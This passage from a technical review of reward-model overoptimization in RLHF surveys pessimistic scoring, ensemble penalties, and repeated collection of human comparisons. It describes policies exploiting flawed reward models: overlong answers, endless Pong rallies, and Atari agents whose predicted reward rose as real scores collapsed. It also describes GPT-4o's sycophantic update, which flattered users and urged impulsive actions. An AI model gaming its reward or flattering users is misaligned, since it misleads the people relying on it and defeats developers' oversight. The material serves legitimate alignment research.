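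The result depends on the choice of reference. Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature vector, which here would make a2 the reference. Measured from a2, the two plain answers become the uncertain ones, with widths of about 10. The policy then picks a2 whichever way the rater judged jargon, and loses 1.1 points. A pessimistic policy stays with its reference unless the data clearly favors something else, so the reference should be a behavior the developer already knows to be acceptable.

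Zhu and colleagues note that this method may not be directly usable with a neural reward model. They suggest a KL penalty instead and regard their theory as a justification for it. The penalty is an adequate substitute only to the extent that the comparisons determine the rewards of the reference policy's usual responses.

### Penalizing disagreement

An ensemble gives a rough lower bound for a neural reward model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores. One takes the mean, which offers no protection against a single member that is far too generous. Another takes the lowest score, which is safe as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the response. Their third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

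mean − λ × variance.

Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that all three are versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who can shift weight toward the members with the lowest scores but pays β for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The score that survives this is

−β × log(average of e^(−score/β)).

As β grows, the penalty for shifting weight increases and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest member. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance, which is the third rule with λ = 1/(2β).

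An earlier example had five members that gave an unfamiliar response scores of 2.9, 0.4, 1.8, 3.6 and 1.3, and all scored a familiar one close to 1.0. The two versions of the formula lower the unfamiliar response's score by very different amounts:

| β | Full formula | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.94 | 1.92 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | −2.04 |

The familiar response's score stays at about 1.0 throughout. At β = 0.5, the full formula still ranks the unfamiliar response higher, while the variance rule ranks the familiar one higher. By then, the variance rule's score for the unfamiliar response is below 0.4, the lowest score from any of the five members, so no weighting of the members could produce it.

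Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the shape of the distribution and one low score can dominate the full formula. They set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty, so loosening the penalty automatically increases caution about uncertain scores. They acknowledge that the two weights serve different purposes and need not match. Their paper derives the rules but reports no experiments, so it doesn't show which value of β works best.

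None of these rules helps much when the members all make the same error, as the five reward models did in scoring the 900-word answer. Subtracting the variance with β = 0.5 lowers that answer's lead only from 6.00 to 5.98, and using the lowest member's score leaves it at 5.8.

### Marking down unfamiliar responses

One can also penalize a response for being unlike ordinary ones, whether or not the reward models disagree about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the policy. On an unusual response the predictor tends to be less accurate, so they select by

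reward score − λ × prediction error.

They trained the predictor on responses to grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 responses to each problem.

| Test | Reward model alone, best n | Reward model alone, n = 512 | Reward model and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
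|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy at 512 draws was well below its peak on all three tests. The penalty prevented most of that decline on GSM8K. Even at the best number of draws, the reward model alone was less accurate than the reward model with the penalty.

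Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary response (last column) was nearly as good on GSM8K and better on the other two tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding strange responses rather than from using the reward model more wisely. Some of it may come from avoiding formatting errors. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the response that the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required answer line. The penalty moved it to 996th place, but a simple check for the answer line would also have caught it.

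Predictors that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately gave worse results at 512 draws, because they also predicted the features of unusual responses well and so failed to flag them. Predicting the features of a random network instead worked much worse, with an accuracy of at most 74.9% at 512 draws.

The predictor learns what is ordinary for the policy, which can differ from what raters compared. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead train the reward model to also predict the next token in its own training data. If the policy chooses a token that this data doesn't support at that point in a response, training assigns that choice the lowest possible value. Supported choices keep their usual values.

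To test whether unsupported tokens signal unreliable scores, they collected responses throughout a training run and compared each with a response from the starting policy. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the new response contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% when it contained an unsupported one. Responses with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on.

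But support is a weaker condition than coverage. In the four-answer example, a1 and a2 appear in nearly all the comparisons, so every token in them has support. Dai and colleagues' method would therefore not change their scores, even though the comparisons hardly determine whether either is better than a plain answer. The method protects against text unlike anything in the data, but not against errors in scoring familiar answers that were never compared with the right alternatives.

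### What caution costs

A penalty for uncertainty also applies to good behavior that raters have not compared. Suppose readers in the four-answer example do value jargon, so a1 is the best answer, with a true score of 1.1. The lower bound for a1 is still −1.57, so the pessimistic policy still picks a3 and loses 1.1 points, more than the greedy policy lost in the original example. The guarantee allows a loss this large because the best answer now has a width of 10.

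Training can also worsen a policy that was already good. In another of Rashidinejad and Tian's examples, the starting policy favors the best choice, but the dataset contains very few comparisons involving it. If that choice loses those comparisons by chance, training lowers its probability. They prove that direct preference optimization and its variants can lose more than 0.1 points this way, again with a probability of at least about 10%. Standard pessimism doesn't solve the problem, because it guarantees only that the trained policy will match the best policy that the data covers well.

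POWER-DL combines pessimistic scores with labels that change during training. When a preference looks untrustworthy, the method moves its label toward a value at which the comparison no longer changes the policy. The policy then keeps its original behavior where there is too little data to justify a change. POWER-DL beat direct preference optimization by up to 13 points on AlpacaEval 2. That supports the method as a whole, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often it preserved good responses that the data covered poorly.

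A more radical objection is that caution early in training can make overoptimization worse later. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model by direct preference optimization with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to its reference. They then trained each version further against an ensemble of three reward models, using accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward. Their measure of overoptimization, which adds up the periods when the normalized learned reward exceeded the normalized true reward, rose with β from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

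The evidence for this is very weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three values of β and report no repeated runs, and three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. They also set the second-stage KL penalty in proportion to β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

The measure is also doubtful because it excludes negative gaps between the two rewards, and the gap was negative most of the time. It reached −3 million in the least cautious run, which suggests that the normalization divided by a number close to zero.

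The results also don't fit the proposed explanation. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β makes the policy's output less varied and pushes it away from the reward model's training data. But output variety was almost identical in all three versions, and the most cautious version's responses were closest to the training data. Their formal proposition is that a higher β reduces variety, while the proof in their appendix shows the opposite. Disagreement between the reward models was, however, higher on the cautious policies' responses, which is worth checking in a larger experiment. For now, the paper gives developers little reason to use a lower β.

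### Which restraint to use

A KL penalty with clipped scores is a sensible default for reinforcement learning when the compared responses came from the reference policy. It needs no extra reward models, and in that case distance from the reference policy is at least loosely related to distance from the data. Developers can't tell from the reward model's score when to stop training, so people should judge responses from several points in the run. If Gao and colleagues' result holds, saving versions of the policy during one long run works as well as training with several penalties. Developers who use direct preference optimization can get similar protection by adding a penalty on fresh, unlabeled responses.

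When the compared responses came from other language models, closeness to the starting policy is much weaker evidence that the scores are reliable, so the restraint on the policy should depend on the comparisons. If the reward model is a linear layer on fixed features, a lower confidence bound on the reward is the best choice, because the developer can calculate the width of every confidence interval. For a fully trained network, Dai and colleagues' test for unsupported tokens at least detects text that the reward model never scored in training.

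Ensembles use the most memory and compute, and are worth using mainly when their members come from different pretrained models. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes an uncertainty estimate that uses less memory and compute and that developers can add to an existing reward model. It suits cases where missing data is a bigger concern than bias inherited from pretraining, because a single reward model can't reveal that bias.

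The simplest way to restrain best-of-n is to keep n small, because n draws can't make any response more than n times as likely. A penalty on unfamiliar responses becomes worthwhile when a developer wants hundreds of draws. The developer should also try selecting by the penalty alone, because adding the reward model made the selection worse on two of Yu and colleagues' three tests.

All these penalties suit a policy that people are about to use, but they are unsuitable for choosing what to show raters next, because they select against the uncertain, high-scoring responses that most need a human judgment.

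## Collecting fresh comparisons as the policy changes

Restraining a policy keeps it near behavior that raters have already compared. To improve the policy much further, a developer needs comparisons of the behavior it is moving toward.

Training shifts the policy toward high-scoring responses, which are scarce in comparisons collected from a weaker policy, so a dataset that covers the first policy well can cover later ones poorly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested their reward models on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest this is because good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contains few of them, and two good responses usually have similar scores. Collecting new comparisons directly fixes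 only the shortage of good responses in the data.

### The collection loop

The remedy is to alternate between optimizing the policy and collecting comparisons:

1. Sample responses to many prompts from the current policy.
2. Have raters compare a random slice of them, plus a slice that includes the highest-scoring and most uncertain responses.
3. Before training on the new judgments, measure how often the reward model agrees with the raters on the random slice.
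4. Retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons together, holding some new pairs back for testing.
5. Continue optimizing the policy, and return to step 1 before it has moved far.

The random slice shows how accurate the reward model is on what the policy now produces. The chosen slice targets errors that optimization is likely to amplify. Accuracy on the chosen slice isn't comparable with ordinary held-out accuracy, because the developer picked pairs that are unusually hard to score.

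Sampling both responses from the current policy can produce too few of the comparisons that matter most. In the example of the 900-word answer, the policy trained at β = 0.5 wrote the long answer about 400 times as often as the short one. In a batch of 400 random pairs from that policy, only about two (0.5%) would contain one of each, and the rest would give no information about length.

Pairing each new response with one from the earlier policy solves this. If raters chose the long answer in 30% of such pairs, its estimated lead would fall from 6 points to about −0.8. Ye and colleagues' formal version of the loop also draws the two responses from different policies.

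The rate of collecting comparisons can change during training. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons at a rate inversely proportional to the training time so far, so the rate halved each time the training time doubled. Early labels keep the policy from learning from a nearly untrained reward model, and later ones cover the new states the policy reaches.

### Early experiments with frozen rewards

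Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting every query at the beginning of training, rather than throughout it. Policies trained on the resulting reward models performed poorly. Rater error can't explain this, because the labels were computer-generated, 700 for each simulated robot and 5,500 for most Atari games. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

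In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons, 500 collected at the start and the rest during training. They then froze the reward model from the best run, which had already worked, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the actual score collapsed. When the researchers kept collecting comparisons, performance sometimes dropped temporarily, but they saw no lasting exploitation of this kind. Annotators could mark down a loophole once it had become a significant part of the agent's behavior.

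However, fresh comparisons can cover only what the agent does. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress, because random exploration rarely produced behavior worth preferring. The agents needed expert demonstrations to bring useful behavior into the data.

A frozen reward model is sometimes good enough. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that freezing the reward model worked in environments where it already captured the true reward. In another environment, where the model didn't capture the true reward, the agent exploited it and performance collapsed.

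### Weekly collection for chatbots

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied the loop to a 52-billion-parameter chatbot. For about five weeks, they retrained their reward models and policies roughly weekly and showed crowdworkers responses from the new policies. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 44,000 from the initial model and 52,000 from best-of-n sampling. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's output less varied, they deployed several versions at once.

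To check that the benefit didn't come only from having more data, they trained two policies on datasets of equal size. One used 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

The reward model still overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer the later policies. Much of the gap arose because the policy wrote only the final reply of each conversation during training, after other models had produced the rest, while the models being compared wrote every reply in the crowdworkers' tests. Developers should therefore collect fresh comparisons from whole conversations with the current policy.

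Which response workers are asked to choose also affects what the data covers. For harmlessness, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the *more* harmful response at each turn. This steered conversations toward bad behavior, so the data contained few examples of thoughtful replies to harmful requests. An early policy scored at the extreme upper end of the harmlessness range in the data, and it recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

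*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, describes a similar weekly process that collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total. Before each round of tuning, Meta collected preferences on responses from the latest models to keep the reward model accurate on them. Annotators also compared the new model with the previous one, which tested for regressions without extra labeling. As a further check, Meta scored the policies with a second reward model trained on public datasets. The two models' scores had not diverged, and the report suggests that the repeated updates may have helped.

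### An audit with 400 fresh pairs

Suppose a reward model agrees with raters on 75% of held-out pairs from its original dataset. After a round of optimization, raters judge 400 random pairs from the new policy, and agreement is 65%. The standard error of the new figure is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 400) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. The fall of 10 points is about four times as large, so it is real. If the original 75% came from 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, which doesn't change the conclusion. With only 100 fresh pairs, the standard error would be 4.8 points and the result would be borderline.

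A real fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the new pairs lie outside the region covered by the reward model's training data, because they may just be harder. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was trained on pairs from all three sources, yet its accuracy still fell from 74% on pairs from the initial model to 70% on best-of-n pairs and 67% on pairs from the later policies.

*Llama 2* gives the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model by how strongly annotators preferred their choice. With invented shares for each kind of pair, those accuracies show how much the mix matters:

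| Annotator's preference | Accuracy | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 25% | 10% |
| Better | 67.5% | 25% | 20% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 25% | 30% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 25% | 40% |
| All pairs | | 66% before | 62% after |

Overall accuracy falls by 4 points although the reward model is exactly as accurate on each kind of pair as before.

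To find out which explanation applies, the developer can average the probability that the reward model gives to the higher-scoring response in each fresh pair. If the average is 66%, the model predicted close calls and was right about as often as its probabilities implied. If the average is 80%, it is overconfident by 15 points on the new responses.

A second, independent judgment of each pair shows how much the reward model's accuracy could improve. If two raters from the same pool agree on 82% of pairs, the best possible accuracy is between 82% and 90%, so a reward model at 65% could still learn a lot from comparisons.

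In that case, the developer should stop optimizing against the reward model and return to the last saved policy on which it was accurate. The developer should then read the pairs the reward model got wrong and look for shared features, such as length, topic or format. Raters can then compare more responses that differ in those features. After retraining, the developer should test the old and new reward models on the same unused fresh pairs, and on the original held-out pairs, before resuming optimization. If accuracy on the fresh pairs hasn't recovered, the labels or the model's features may be the cause.

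If the pairs are simply close calls, training can continue, but the developer should expect smaller gains.

### How developers refresh rewards now

Many recent projects collect fresh responses without collecting fresh human judgments. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open training recipe, describes reinforcement learning on the policy's own responses, scored by the publicly available reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, with no new human labels. The reward model had trouble scoring responses to one dataset's broad, complex instructions consistently during training. Fresh responses expose such problems, but the reward model can't learn from those responses unless someone or something judges them. The same is true of the unlabeled responses that Song and colleagues used to compute a KL penalty.

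In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind collected new responses and new judgments as they trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They updated the policy and the reward model after every 64 choices between responses. For each prompt, they generated 16 responses from the policy and selected the pair for which the predicted outcome varied most across an ensemble of 100 small networks. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the resulting policy matched one trained on 200,000 choices between responses from the initial model.

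Updating after each batch also avoids repeatedly retraining from scratch. If a developer collects data in eight equal rounds and retrains on all the data so far after each one, the reward model processes 4.5 times as many comparisons as in a single pass, or 8.5 times as many with 16 rounds. But earlier online methods often collapsed partway through training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

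Their projected thousandfold saving at a million choices is an extrapolation. The rater was a larger reward model trained on human feedback, and the same model judged the final policies, so the experiment couldn't reveal errors in that model's judgments. Choosing uncertain pairs may not help in other settings. Ibarz and colleagues had found no gain over choosing clips at random, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no reliable gain with fresh responses from one policy.

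Other methods reuse a fixed set of human data. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) trains a reward model to distinguish the policy's responses from human demonstrations. When the researchers froze the reward model, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. Refitting it to recent responses suppressed this length shortcut but didn't always improve win rates. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) takes a similar approach to training a model that writes critiques. Each training iteration recalibrates the model that scores those critiques on a human-labeled set, then uses it to score the rest of the data.

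AI systems can also judge responses or revise the criteria. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model evaluates the policy's responses to determine whether the scoring rubric needs a patch against exploitation or a higher standard. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) studies reward models that learn from the policy's responses without new human labels. One of its baselines labels the highest-scoring response in each group the winner and the lowest-scoring one the loser. Such a label would reinforce the original mistake on the 900-word answer.

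A separate AI judge may catch that mistake, but its judgments also need to be checked. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cautions that even a large reference judge that agrees with a fixed dataset may still be unreliable on responses from later policies. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other can end up relying on the same shortcuts unless something outside the loop corrects them. For tasks that people can judge, the most direct correction is to collect a small set of human judgments in every round.

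### The GPT-4o rollback

Real users are another source of fresh feedback. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on users' interactions with chatbots and proposes updating the reward models with new interactions as future work. An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows why such feedback needs separate checks.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

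The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favor agreeable answers.

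Before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people rate agreeable answers highly, a sycophantic model can do well on those measures too. An audit of a new reward signal therefore needs judgments from a different source, such as experts who apply a written standard. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations and block launches over behavioral problems even when user trials looked good.

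### What fresh comparisons cost and miss

Collecting judgments takes time, and the policy shouldn't change much while the developer waits for them. Christiano and colleagues' raters took 3 to 5 seconds to compare two short clips. If comparing two long answers takes two minutes, an audit of 400 pairs takes about 13 hours of rater time, not counting any second judgments.

Raters may also be unable to judge the new behavior. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, and agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. An audit by the same raters can't detect errors they share with the reward model, including errors they make because they see only part of what the policy did. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as responses grow more complex. They suggest having a person check an AI-written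 argument for why one response is better, but they didn't test this.

Random samples miss rare behavior. If a policy does something harmful once in 10,000 responses, an audit of 400 pairs, or 800 responses, has only an 8% chance of including it. Auditors can instead score a much larger sample with the reward model and show raters the highest-scoring responses. This helps when the harmful behavior scores highly, which is also when optimization would make it more common. When it doesn't score highly, people have to try to provoke it.

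AI raters can screen more responses, but when harmful ones are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. *RLVP* (2026) tested a policy as its own critic. The critic caught every violation of a rule but also raised false alarms about 6% of the time. At those rates, screening 100,000 responses, 10 of them harmful, would flag all 10 along with about 6,000 harmless ones. People could review the flagged responses, but the flags would make a poor reward. In *RLVP*, training on the critic's judgments failed whether the critic was frozen or updated, while training on an exact rule worked.

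Focusing training on new behavior can damage old abilities. Meta trained the third version of its Llama 2 chat model only on responses from the second, and the model got worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all earlier versions fixed this, according to Meta's report, which gives no figures. A reward model can lose accuracy in the same way if new comparisons crowd out old ones. Developers should keep the old comparisons in the training mix and report accuracy separately on held-out pairs from each round, since a combined average could hide a decline on the oldest pairs.
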